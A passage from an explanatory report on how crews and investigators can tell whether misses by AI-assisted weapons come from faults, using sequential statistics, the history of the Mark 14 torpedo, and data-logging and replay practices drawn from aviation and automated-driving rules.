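Both drones have since passed German trials with live warheads, in which they had to show that they reliably hit set targets and that the warhead worked. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) places the trials in one week of November 2026, but hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that Virtus passed in late August and only the HX-2 in November. The procurement office did not disclose how many shots it fired or how many hit, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026). Three hits in three shots would be compatible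 with a true hit rate as low as 37 per cent, and 20 in 20 with one as low as 86 per cent. The pass is good news about the drones, but without these counts an outsider cannot tell how strong the evidence of their reliability is. The drones must still complete qualification before Germany can buy them in series, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

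### Deciding after each shot

An operator at the front can't wait for 17 launches before judging a weapon. After each miss, the operator has to decide whether to use the next munition or stop and look for a fault, which requires a rule that can be applied one result at a time.

Suppose that a weapon hits 90 per cent of the time when it works properly and 60 per cent of the time when it has a fault. A miss is then four times as likely with the fault (40 per cent) as without it (10 per cent), so each miss multiplies the odds of a fault by 4. A hit is only two-thirds as likely with the fault as without it, so each hit multiplies the odds by 2/3. It therefore takes between three and four hits to cancel the effect of one miss.

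The operator also needs a starting estimate of how likely a fault is, called a prior. If one weapon in 20 has the fault, the odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. One miss makes them 4 to 19, or 17 per cent, and a second miss in a row makes them 16 to 19, or 46 per cent. If there is a hit between the two misses, the chance of a fault is 36 per cent. For a weapon that has just come back from repair, the operator might use a prior of 30 per cent instead, and then one miss makes a fault more likely than not.

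| Misses in a row | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a fault, 5% prior | Chance of a fault, 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 1 | 4 | 17% | 63% |
| 2 | 16 | 46% | 87% |
| 3 | 64 | 77% | 96% |

The statistician Abraham Wald turned this kind of running product into a formal test for the US war effort in the 1940s. The tester starts at 1 and multiplies by 4 for each miss and by 2/3 for each hit. Before the first shot, the tester chooses two error rates, for example a 5 per cent chance of condemning a healthy weapon and a 10 per cent chance of clearing a faulty one. These set two limits:

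- At 0.90/0.05, or 18, the tester declares a fault.
- At 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, the tester declares the weapon healthy.
- Between the limits, the tester fires again.

Two straight misses bring the product to 16, just below the upper limit, and a third takes it over. Six straight hits bring it down to 0.088, which is low enough to judge the weapon healthy. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about eight shots for a faulty weapon and nine for a healthy one. Counting through all the possible sequences gives an average between nine and ten, because the product moves in large steps and tends to overshoot the limits. Firing that many shots takes a few minutes with a rifle, but it would use up most of the stock of a unit with a dozen loitering munitions.

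The 5 per cent error rate is how often healthy weapons fail the test. It does not mean that a weapon that fails is 95 per cent certain to be faulty. When only one weapon in 20 has the fault, a product of exactly 18 makes the odds of a fault 18 to 19, so the chance is still slightly below half. Stopping to check the weapon may well be sensible at that point, but scrapping it would not be.

The result also depends on how bad the suspected fault is. If the fault lowers the hit rate only from 90 to 80 per cent, each miss doubles the odds that the weapon is faulty, and by Wald's approximation a decision takes over 50 shots. A single crew is unlikely to notice that fault from its own results. If the fault lowers the hit rate to 5 per cent, a miss multiplies the odds by 9.5 and a hit divides them by 18. One hit nearly rules out a fault that severe, but not a milder one.

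### Misses that share a cause

With the same factors of 4 and 2/3, the nine misses and five hits in Ukraine would multiply the odds by about 35,000. But multiplying the factors is valid only if the flights are independent, like coin tosses. Flights on the same day share the weather, the enemy's jammers, the crew, the ground station and often a production batch. DW's reporter watched an HX-2 crew abort a mission because cloud had made navigation difficult, and a second drone launched that afternoon would have met the same cloud.

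Suppose, as an extreme example, that jamming makes every shot miss on one afternoon in ten. On the other afternoons a healthy weapon always hits, and a faulty one hits two times in three. The overall hit rates are still 90 and 60 per cent, and one miss still multiplies the odds of a fault by 4. But a healthy weapon misses its first three shots on 10 per cent of afternoons, and a faulty one on 13 per cent. Three misses in one afternoon therefore multiply the odds of a fault by only 1.3, rather than the 64 they would if the misses were independent. With a 5 per cent prior, the chance of a fault is 17 per cent after the first miss, 10 per cent after the second and 7 per cent after the third, because a run of misses is more likely to come from jamming than from a fault.

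Real conditions are less clear-cut, but an operator learns more from three misses on three different days than from three in a row. The same applies to successes, since 17 launches in one week of good weather count as fewer than 17 independent trials. This also weakens the comparison between Munster and Ukraine. If the 14 missions took place on only four or five days, one stretch of heavy jamming could account for most of the misses, and the figure of one in 16,000 would greatly overstate the evidence.

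### Unequal targets

A hit rate of 90 per cent is an average over the targets the weapon happened to attack. A weapon with no fault might hit 95 per cent of parked trucks and 50 per cent of moving vehicles, which averages 90 per cent if it attacks eight parked trucks for every moving vehicle. If a fault reduces both rates by a third, the average falls to 60 per cent. A miss against a parked truck then multiplies the odds of a fault by about 7, and a miss against a moving vehicle by only 1.3. An operator who uses 4, the figure from the average hit rates, for both will worry too much about missing a moving vehicle and too little about missing a parked truck.

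The HX-2's tests differed in this way. The drones in the German tests carried no live warheads, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report quoted by IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist research group. Kohanets and Frolova report that Bundeswehr footage from another range shows munitions attacking a truck-sized target. Helsing says that in Portugal some targets moved and the drones had no satellite navigation. At the front, people are also trying to shoot the drone down. A hit rate from one of these settings is a poor baseline for another, and a crew that moves from easy targets to hard ones will hit less often even though nothing has broken.

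### Launches that nobody counts

The hit rate also depends on which attempts are counted. On the mission that DW's reporter watched, the HX-2's motor failed to start. On the next try the drone took off, but the crew had to abort the flight. On its next deployment the crew hit a truck. The crew therefore had one hit in three attempted launches, one in two flights, or one in one completed attack.

Die Welt's figures for one Ukrainian unit, quoted by IMI, show the same effect on a larger scale. About 40 per cent of the unit's missions ended in a hit or near hit. Nearly a fifth of the drones crashed at launch or went missing in flight because of jamming or technical defects. Another 15 per cent or so were lost to enemy fire or failed because the target tracking malfunctioned. Leaving out the drones that crashed or went missing raises the success rate from 40 to about 50 per cent. Leaving out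 the other 15 per cent as well raises it to about 62. Both categories of loss mix enemy action with malfunctions, so an analyst cannot tell from these figures how often the weapon itself was at fault.

Excluding launch failures is reasonable for judging whether the guidance works, but it misleads a commander who wants to know how many drones it takes to destroy a truck. If only a quarter of the drones can launch, as the ministry presentation claimed, and 36 per cent of those hit, then only 9 per cent of the drones that a crew unpacks will hit. (The two figures may come from different tests, so 9 per cent is only an illustration.) Stark's record in Kenya is also ambiguous. According to Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark*, the company brought four drones and launched two. Nobody can know what the other two would have done, and if the company held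 them back because the first two had missed, the count of two misses in two launches partly reflects a decision to stop.

The definition of a hit can also vary between sources. Army Recognition counts the two near misses in Lithuania separately from the 15 hits, while Die Welt's figure of 40 per cent includes near hits. By Die Welt's definition, the HX-2 succeeded in all 17 of its Lithuanian engagements.

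## Can a crew find the fault by its own tests?

A crew can infer from a run of misses that something is probably wrong, but not what. It can narrow down the cause by running the weapon's self-test, confirming its zero, repeating the shot in manual mode, swapping parts, or firing in different light or at a different range.

### What each check rules out

In a built-in self-test, the weapon compares its own electronics with stored values. A failed test usually points to a dead sensor or a bad connection, but a pass is harder to interpret. In an invented example, a crew that has seen several misses puts the chance of a hardware fault at 30 per cent, of software that recognises targets badly in these conditions at 20 per cent, and of bad luck at 50 per cent. The self-test catches 90 per cent of hardware faults and 5 per cent of recognition problems, and never raises a false alarm. After a pass,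 the chance of a hardware fault falls to 4 per cent, but the chance of a recognition problem rises to 26 per cent, because the test normally can't check whether the object the weapon is tracking is a drone.

To confirm zero, the shooter turns the fire control off and fires a few careful shots at a paper target at a known distance. Suppose the shots scatter with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres at 100 metres, and the sight has shifted by one milliradian, which moves every shot 10 centimetres. The average position of five shots is uncertain by only about 2 centimetres (5/√5), so the shift is obvious. Firing at a drone would take far more rounds to reveal it, because the shooter sees only whether each shot hit or missed. Because the paper target is stationary, this test can't check the fire control's estimate of a target's speed.

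Manual mode means unlocking the rifle sight, or flying a munition by hand all the way to the target. If the misses stop, the fault is in something the automatic mode adds. If they continue, the cause may be something both modes share, such as the barrel or the ammunition. But people rarely hit a moving drone unaided, so manual misses against one prove little. A stationary target gives a clearer comparison, but it won't reveal a fault that affects only moving targets.

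Swapping parts works best with two weapons, one good and one bad. If the good rifle starts missing with the other's sight, and the bad one stops missing with the good sight, the sight is at fault. The crew should check the zero before removing anything, because remounting and zeroing a sight can fix a loose mount without anyone noticing it. Swapping can't find a fault that every unit has, and sights running the same software version share all of its errors.

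Changing the light tests the software's recognition, and changing the range helps separate errors that grow differently with distance. Some of these tests need no ammunition. A crew can fly its own drone past trees, open sky and buildings while a shooter locks on with an unloaded rifle and watches whether the sight's tracking box stays on the drone. The crew should change one condition at a time so it can tell which one mattered.

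| Check | Can isolate | Cannot isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Dead sensor, failed processor, broken connection | Wrong lock, poor recognition, shifted zero |
| Zero on a known target | Misaligned sight, bad ammunition batch | Speed, delay and lock errors |
| Manual mode | A fault somewhere in the automatic functions | Which function it is |
| Exchanging one part | A defect in that one part | A defect in the design or shared software |
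| Changed light or range | Poor recognition in some conditions; errors that depend on distance | A fault that is the same everywhere |

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The best-documented case of users diagnosing an automatic weapon is the Mark 14 torpedo, which US submarines took to war in December 1941. The crew aimed it, set its running depth and fired. A gyroscope then steered it, and a pressure-sensing mechanism held its depth. The Mark 6 exploder set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a hull or when the exploder sensed a ship's magnetic field. A Mark 14 cost over $10,000, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*, so captains had trained with dummy warheads. Most fired their first live torpedo at a Japanese ship.

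Complaints began at once. The submarine Sargo fired 13 torpedoes in December without a hit. It fired 12 on Christmas Eve alone, the last four from a textbook position, according to the naval historian Samuel Cox (2017) in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. Seadragon fired eight on its first patrol and scored one hit. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that submarines defending Luzon in the Philippines made 45 attacks with at least 96 torpedoes and sank three ships.

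The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the crews. In late January 1942 it sent a team to inspect the submarines. Matthews quotes an officer who prepared a torpedo while the team leader watched. The leader turned a gyroscope the wrong way round, and the officer corrected it. The leader pointed out no mistakes by the crew, yet his report blamed the submariners for all the torpedo problems. Some captains lost their commands for supposed incompetence or timidity, and Cox thinks that judgement was fair in some cases.

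The Bureau had some evidence for its view. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of its wartime history, notes that some captains reported hits with over 60 per cent of their shots and others with under 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same theatre. Skill and luck must explain part of that gap. But the gap cannot show that the torpedoes were sound, because a fault in every torpedo would lower every crew's hit rate.

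### Three shots through a fishing net

Charles Lockwood took over the submarines based in Western Australia in the spring of 1942. His captains reported that well-aimed torpedoes were passing under their targets, and he believed them. In June he had a fishing net strung across a bay at Albany, and the submarine Skipjack fired three torpedoes through it, with dummy warheads that weighed as much as live ones. Two torpedoes set to run at 10 feet (3 metres) tore holes at 25 and 18 feet. The third, set at zero, tore one at 11 feet.

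The errors were 15, 8 and 11 feet, an average of just over 11. With so few shots, a 95 per cent interval for the average error runs from about 3 to 20 feet, so the test showed that the torpedoes ran deep but not exactly how deep. By then submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, but those shots had not shown whether the torpedoes ran deep, because a captain who saw no explosion could not tell a deep torpedo from a badly aimed one.

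The Bureau objected to how the torpedoes had been prepared. In July the submarine Saury fired five more at the net, and all ran deep (Trotter, 2017, *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan*). The Bureau then ran its own tests and on 1 August conceded a depth error of 10 feet. Skipjack's captain, James Coe, had already complained that an 8,500-mile patrol was "an undesirable manner of gaining information" that was available near any torpedo station.

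Newport, the Rhode Island station that built and tested the torpedoes, had missed the error because its measuring instrument had the same flaw. A technical history from the Naval Submarine League explains that water flowing past a moving torpedo changes the pressure on its skin. At 45 knots, the extra pressure at the nose equals that of 88 feet of seawater. The depth mechanism took its reading near the tail, where the flow makes the pressure lower than the true depth would produce. If the pressure there were too low by only a tenth of the nose figure, the torpedo would run about nine feet too deep.

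Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the test head. Like the torpedo's own depth sensor, the recorder measured pressure, and at its position the reading was too low by almost the same amount. It therefore wrongly showed the torpedo running at its set depth. Both instruments read correctly in a tank of still water, because flow past the torpedo caused the error. A self-test has the same weakness if it compares two parts of a weapon with each other, or checks them under conditions in which the error doesn't arise. The net worked because it measured depth without using pressure.

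Newport had occasionally fired torpedoes through nets before the war. According to *Torpedoes*, when the nets and the recorder disagreed, it discounted the nets, partly because they did not hang straight in a current. Its test heads were also lighter than the live warheads, which added to the error at sea. In 1938, practice torpedoes off California surfaced with mud on their heads in 90 feet of water, but the Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance.

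### Explosions that were not hits

Submarine crews corrected the depth by setting their torpedoes 10 feet shallower. More of them then reached their targets at the right depth, but many exploded too early. The magnetic part of the exploder reacted to changes in the horizontal magnetic field, and Newport had tested it where the earth's field slopes steeply. Nearer the equator the field is flatter and a ship disturbs it further out to the sides, so a torpedo could explode 50 feet short of the hull. This problem had been much less visible while the torpedoes ran far below their targets.

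On 9 April 1943, the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from under 900 yards. The crew heard seven explosions, which would normally mean seven hits, but all seven torpedoes had gone off early and did only light damage.

Captains believed that about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded prematurely, while the Bureau calculated no more than 2 per cent from their combat reports. Firing more torpedoes would not have settled the disagreement, because an early explosion looks much like a hit through a periscope. Claims of sinkings were just as unreliable. US submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 ships, but the total fell to 109 when checked against Japanese records, according to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*. That correction raised the average number of torpedoes fired per sinking from about seven to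 about 13.

Lockwood, by now in command at Pearl Harbor, had better evidence. Cox reports that US codebreakers had read Japanese radio messages describing torpedoes exploding early. On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic feature. Ralph Christie, who had led the exploder's design and now commanded the submarines in Australia, kept it in use there until March 1944.

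### USS Tinosa and the cliff

With the magnetic feature off, the torpedo depended on its contact exploder. On 24 July 1943 the submarine Tinosa found Japan's largest tanker, the Tonan Maru No. 3, sailing without an escort. Lawrence Daspit, Tinosa's captain, fired six torpedoes from long range at an oblique angle. They stopped the tanker, though accounts differ on which ones exploded. Daspit then moved to 875 yards, square to the tanker's side, and fired nine more torpedoes one at a time, all of which hit without exploding.

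The crew had pulled six of those nine out of their tubes and checked them before firing. One torpedo struck the hull, turned and leapt out of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," Daspit wrote in the patrol report, which the Submarine Force Museum quotes. He took the last torpedo home, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

A mid-1943 report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command had listed only nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, but Tinosa had as many in one morning. Within a month another submarine, Haddock, fired 11 torpedoes at a tanker it had already damaged, and none exploded. This second case made a careless crew or a bad batch a less likely cause.

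Tinosa's own attack contained the clue, since the shots that hit at an angle had produced explosions and those that hit squarely had not. But Daspit had also changed the range, and the tanker had stopped, so nobody could tell which change mattered. Checking each torpedo for defects could not help, because each one was built as designed.

At the end of August, Lockwood's staff had live torpedoes fired at the underwater cliffs of Kahoolawe, a Hawaiian island. Two exploded, but the third did not. Divers recovered it, and an inspection showed that the firing pin had moved but had struck the primer cap too weakly to set it off. The staff then dropped ten dummy warheads from a crane onto a steel plate 90 feet below, and seven failed. An object that falls 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the torpedo's top speed. (*Torpedoes* gives the height as 900 feet, presumably a misprint, since that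 fall would end at over 140 knots.) When the staff tilted the plate so that the warheads struck a glancing blow, the exploder worked every time.

The pin slid at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. Another Naval Submarine League article reports that a square hit stopped the torpedo with a force of about 500 times gravity, which created 190 pounds of friction between the pin and its guides. The same mechanism had worked in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but at 46 knots the forces were nearly twice as large. Captains who aimed for square hits, as their training recommended, were therefore the most likely to get duds. A lighter pin solved the problem, and the submarine Barb sailed with 20 modified torpedoes on 30 September 1943.

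### Why one repair did not restore performance

The faults acted one after another, so a torpedo stopped by one fault never reached the next. In a hypothetical example of 100 well-aimed torpedoes, 60 run under the ship, 10 per cent of the rest explode early (the captains' estimate) and 70 per cent of those that strike are duds (the drop-test result). The figure of 60 is invented, and the example leaves out torpedoes that passed under a ship and exploded there.

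| Repaired so far | Pass under | Explode early | Strike but fail | Strike and explode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 4 | 25 | 11 |
| Depth | 0 | 10 | 63 | 27 |
| Depth and magnetic feature | 0 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

After the depth repair, early explosions and duds both more than double. A crew could easily blame the repair, although successes more than double too. Disconnecting the magnetic feature then adds only three successes, which a crew could take as proof that the feature was never the problem. Matthews describes a similar pattern in the historical record, writing that sinkings did not rise dramatically after the depth correction and that failures seemed to increase after Nimitz's order.

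One fault could also compensate for another. A torpedo set to strike a ship's side might run too deep, pass under the keel and explode there because of the magnetic feature. The captain would record a success and have no reason to suspect a depth fault.

Each test that worked examined one function by itself. The net test measured depth without an explosion, and the crane test checked the exploder without a torpedo that ran properly. Neither test required the other faults to be fixed first, so the Navy could have found all three before the war.

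### How far the comparison holds

A drone crew today is in much the same position as Daspit was. It cannot see how the weapon controls itself after launch, it has few munitions, and the people who built the weapon know more about it and have reasons to suspect the user. The Mark 14 also shows that a crew can find a fault without understanding the mechanism if it measures the right thing, as Lockwood's staff did by measuring holes in a net, which required no knowledge of water flow.

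But every Mark 14 kept the same faults until somebody altered it, so Saury's crew could repeat Skipjack's test a month later and expect the same result. An AI-assisted weapon may receive new software between two shots, and then the second shot tests a different weapon. Even with unchanged software, an error may depend on the exact pictures the camera took. A steel plate can reproduce the impact against a tanker, but a crew can hardly reproduce the moment when a bird crossed behind a drone in fading light. Ten good locks the next day would not show that the tracker had worked the day before. If the weapon saved its pictures, an engineer can often repeat the error by feeding them to the same software version.

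The submariners could also repair the fault themselves by making a lighter firing pin in their own workshop, whereas most crews cannot rewrite a manufacturer's tracking software. Once the manufacturer has a correction, it can send it to every unit within days, but a new error can spread just as fast.

### How units and makers exchange failure reports

Crews depend on manufacturers for most repairs, so the reports they exchange matter. In July 2026 the US Army tested several armed drones during a ten-day exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. It kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers had to manage without them. This made the trial more realistic, but the companies could not immediately tell operator error from malfunction, as DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports.

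One soldier, Corporal Emiliano Lopez, said the Rogue 1 drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and pack away, and had a 30-second delay. A spokesman for its maker, Teledyne FLIR, called the delay "suspect", questioned what had gone wrong with this user's set-up, and said the company had been given very little time to train the operators. He may be right, but a badly trained user and a slow drone can lead to the same complaint, just as bad aim and deep-running torpedoes did in 1942.

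Anduril, by contrast, accepted soldiers' complaints that its Bolt-M drone overheated, and said it was speeding up changes to procedures, software and cooling. Its staff had already given soldiers a "cheat sheet" for overheating. The complaints were easier to believe because the heat affected other equipment too, and soldiers were laying iced T-shirts over it.

The Army's test command works more systematically, comparing soldiers' complaints with digital logs from the same system and passing the findings to developers and users. However, it concentrated on the Army's new command network, and the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed either said their drones were not connected to it or did not know. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected. A separate Army command said observers also wrote down soldiers' lessons about the drones and combined them for senior leaders. That preserves the complaints,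 but without matching data an engineer may not be able to find the cause.

Some companies have used reports from the front in Ukraine to fix their products. Quantum Systems publicly acknowledged that its Vector reconnaissance drone had problems there with data flow and electronic warfare, and then fixed them, according to Resilience Media. A person close to the British defence ministry told the same outlet that a large established manufacturer might have similar failures but would fix them privately at its own test centre. A buyer would then receive a better weapon but might never learn how it had failed before.

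Reports can also fail to reach the people who need them, as happened before the Lohatla accident with the report about the gun pin that had failed abroad. A report that does arrive may not be enough to settle a dispute. To judge Lopez's complaint, Teledyne would need to know when he gave each command and when the drone responded.

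## What must be recorded so that a miss can be explained?

Two time-stamped entries, one for the soldier's command and one for the drone's response, could settle the dispute over the Rogue 1's 30-second delay. Explaining a miss takes more data, because errors in range, speed and timing can all send a bullet to the same place. Telling them apart requires a log, a time-stamped record of what the operator did and what the weapon sensed, computed, displayed and did.

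Much of the published work on such logs comes from civil robotics. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes an "ethical black box" for AI systems, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. The box continuously stores sensor data, internal state, decisions, the behaviour of the system and its operator, and the effects. For an AI-assisted weapon, this means recording about a dozen items.

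| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sensor frames | Was the target visible, and what else was in the picture? |
| Track position and velocity | Where did the software place the target, and what speed did it compute? |
| Lock changes | Did the lock move to another object, and when? |
| Confidence values | How clearly did the chosen object beat the alternatives? |
| Aim solution | Does the aim point follow from the range, speed and ballistic figures? |
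| Software and model version | Which program produced this result? |
| Settings | Which mode, ammunition type and zero did the weapon use? |
| Operator inputs | When did the operator lock on, pull the trigger or override? |
| Displayed picture | What could the operator see at that moment? |
| Link quality | Did the video arrive late or break up? |
| Navigation status | How good was the munition's estimate of its own position? |
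| Common clock | In what order did all this happen? |

A confidence value is the score the software gives to a possible match. The log should include the runner-up's score too, since a drone at 0.81 is a much less certain lock when a bird scores 0.79 than when nothing else scores above 0.3. The log should also include the picture the pilot saw, because with a video delay of 0.2 seconds the pilot and the onboard tracker are working from different frames. It should record the software version as well, because armed forces buy hardware over decades while the AI models in it may change within hours, as Sofia, Mendez and colleagues point out in *Software-Defined Defence* (2026).

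Even a complete log lacks the target's true speed and distance. In a trial, the target drone can carry its own recorder. In combat, an analyst must estimate the drone's speed and distance from the frames, including those taken after the shot, which the sight did not have when it released the trigger. The frames show direction more accurately than distance. If each pixel covers 0.1 milliradians, a 30-centimetre drone at 200 metres is 15 pixels wide, and a measurement error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 13 metres. An estimate that accurate can show that the rangefinder measured the distance to a treeline 100 metres behind the drone, but it can't reveal a rangefinder error of five metres.

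### How much data this is

Twenty minutes of video at 5 Mbit/s takes up 750 MB (5 million bits × 1,200 seconds ÷ 8). The other items take up much less space. Fifty 4-byte numbers, stored 30 times a second, come to 7.2 MB over the same 20 minutes. A rifle sight normally comes back with the soldier, so the recording can be kept on a memory card in the sight. A 64 GB card would hold about 28 hours of video and numbers.

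But compressed video differs slightly from what the tracker processed, because compression discards fine detail, such as a distant drone. Uncompressed frames of 640 by 512 pixels, at one byte per pixel, would fill 11.8 GB in 20 minutes. The sight could keep compressed video throughout and uncompressed frames only for the seven seconds before and after each shot, which would take about 138 MB per shot. It should also protect those clips from being overwritten, or a soldier who leaves the sight on all day may erase the record of a miss from that morning.

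A loitering munition destroys its memory on impact, so it must send any data needed later by radio before then. The 50 numbers need 48 kbit/s, about a hundredth of the bandwidth the video uses, so a link too weak for video may still carry them. Jamming that cuts the link entirely stops both the numbers and the video, usually just as terminal guidance takes over.

Engineers can reduce the loss by choosing what to send first. The ground station can store the software version and settings before launch. When the munition locks on, it can send a 100-by-100-pixel picture of the selected object, which takes less than two seconds at 48 kbit/s. Each later packet can repeat the previous second's numbers in case a packet is lost. A second drone can film the impact from a distance, but the film will not show what the munition's software was following. A crash-proof recorder like an aircraft's would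 add weight to a small munition, and the enemy would often find it first.

SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the vehicle engineers' association, notes that a driving system could be the only source of evidence about a collision. The same is true of many munitions when they miss, but they are less likely than a car to survive, so data stored on board may be lost.

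### Replaying the shot

Suppose a soldier in a trial misses the drone from the earlier example, which is 200 metres away and crossing at 15 metres per second. The sight's log gives the right range but a speed of 13.5 metres per second. The drone has recorded its own flight, and a spotter's camera has filmed the shot.

The investigator first has to align the devices' clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts per million, or 24 milliseconds over 20 minutes, and the drone flies 36 centimetres in those 24 milliseconds. The investigator looks for events that several devices recorded. A shot jolts the sight's motion sensor and is audible on the camera's soundtrack, so one shot near the start and another near the end show how far apart the two clocks are and how fast they drift relative to each other. If the camera stood 50 metres from the rifle, the investigator also has to subtract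 about 0.15 seconds for the sound to arrive. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes that every operational record contain both the recorder's time and the robot's own time, in case the two differ.

Next, the investigator runs the recorded frames, range readings and rifle movements through the same software version with the same settings. The replay should produce the logged lock, speed and aim point. If it does not, the reconstruction is missing something, and the investigator will learn little from further experiments with it.

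The investigator changes one input only after this, then compares the results. With the speed corrected to 15 metres per second, the computed aim point moves 37.5 centimetres forward, and the simulated bullet passes through the drone. The speed error is therefore enough to explain the miss. To find the source of that error, the investigator can correct an earlier input, the figure for the rifle's swing. If the speed estimate then rises to 15 metres per second, the software had failed to subtract the swing properly.

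Changing one input at a time can also miss the cause when two inputs are wrong. Suppose the sight made the same speed error and ignored a delay of 25 milliseconds. Each error puts the bullet about 37 centimetres behind the drone, so together they put it roughly 75 centimetres behind. Correcting either one alone still leaves a miss, and a hasty investigator would conclude that neither mattered. If no single correction produces a hit, the test has to correct inputs in pairs.

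Learned perception needs a slightly different experiment. If the lock jumped to a bird, the investigator can paint the bird out of the frames and see whether the lock now stays on the drone. But the software may react to the editing itself, because edited pictures are unfamiliar to it, so the investigator can also paint out an equally large patch of empty sky as a control and try several ways of filling the gap.

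### What defeats a replay

An investigator can replay the recorded frames from a self-steering munition with the lock moved back to the right vehicle, but the frames are valid only up to the first steering command that this changes. After that, the drone would have turned differently and its camera would have taken other pictures, so the investigator needs a simulator, which has its own errors in the scenery and the flight.

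Even a short gap in the recorded frames can also change the tracker's stored picture of the target and make the replay lock onto something else. The weapon itself may have skipped some of the camera's frames while its processor was busy or hot, so the log has to identify the frames that the tracker processed.

An untraceable update can spoil the comparison unnoticed, because the version label may still read 4.2 after somebody has changed a threshold or retrained the model. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file, changes if any part of the file does. Logging the hash identifies the program, but the manufacturer must also have kept a copy of that program.

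Finally, some computations do not repeat exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of an addition can therefore affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Processors that add many numbers at once may add them in a different order each time. The difference is normally harmless, but when a drone and a bird have almost the same score, it can determine which of them gets the lock, and every later frame builds on that choice. The investigator can therefore run the replay 100 times. If the lock jumps to the bird in 30 of those runs, the software has a weakness with this scene, even though any single replay may differ from the log.

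### How civil recorders compare

Flight recorders came into use in larger aircraft in 1958. They first stored navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Winfield and colleagues write that modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters, including the heading, speed and altitude selected on the autopilot, so an investigator can compare what the pilots requested with what the aircraft did. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's crash recorder keeps as little as 30 seconds.

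UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and distance automatically on motorway-type roads. Each car must have a data store that records when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, fails severely or detects a collision. Each entry includes the reason, if there is one, and the date, time and software version. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. The data must survive a crash of specified severity and a loss of power, and must be protected against manipulation.

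These entries mainly establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They don't include pictures or the positions of other vehicles, so they could not explain why the software failed to notice a motorcycle. They also take up very little space. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 timestamps with six months of use, which would be a quarter of a megabyte at 100 bytes each. The clock has to be accurate to within one second, which is enough to establish who was driving, but a drone at 15 metres per second flies 15 metres in that time.

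The requirement to record the software version with every event would suit weapons. By contrast, the draft by Winfield and colleagues makes the robot's version number optional and stores it in a single record about the robot, so an update between two incidents could leave the first with the wrong version. Most of the draft's sensor fields are also optional because robots differ so much, but a weapon's log should make more of its fields mandatory.

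Newer rules for automated driving, adopted by a UN forum in June 2026, require records that are more useful for explaining perception errors. Vehicles must record safety-relevant data and make it available for oversight, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. An April correction to the draft made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object, and blocking the regulation would take objections from more than a fifth of them.

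A weapon's recorder can't rely on a collision to trigger it, because a miss doesn't cause one. Every shot or launch would have to trigger a recording instead. Even then, if the software never detected a target, there might be no shot and so no recording. Continuous recording solves this, as does a button that lets the soldier save the last minute.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades transparency instead of listing data fields. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which has separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already offers, and some higher levels require techniques that researchers were still developing. A rifle sight with an excellent log could score well on the investigator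 scale but poorly on the user scale, because the soldier sees only a box and an aim point.

The published material on weapons is mostly more general than Regulation 157, which specifies the events to record, how to timestamp them and the connector for reading the log. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN disarmament institute UNIDIR, asks how predictable and understandable an AI weapon should be in a given use. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, write that policies on responsible military AI generally call for systems to be traceable and explainable. They also mention limited bandwidth and unstable signals as problems of military robotics, and both affect how much of a log can be transmitted. Armed forces may well have detailed log specifications in their contracts, but outsiders can't compare those with the civil rules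 unless somebody publishes them.

### What a recorded approval proves

A log entry such as "14:03:07.2, operator approved target" proves only that someone pressed a button. Whether that person could judge the target depends on what the screen showed, how long it had been showing it, what else needed their attention and whether they could check the target independently. If the picture of the target was 12 pixels wide and the operator approved it 0.8 seconds after it appeared, they had very little basis for judging it.

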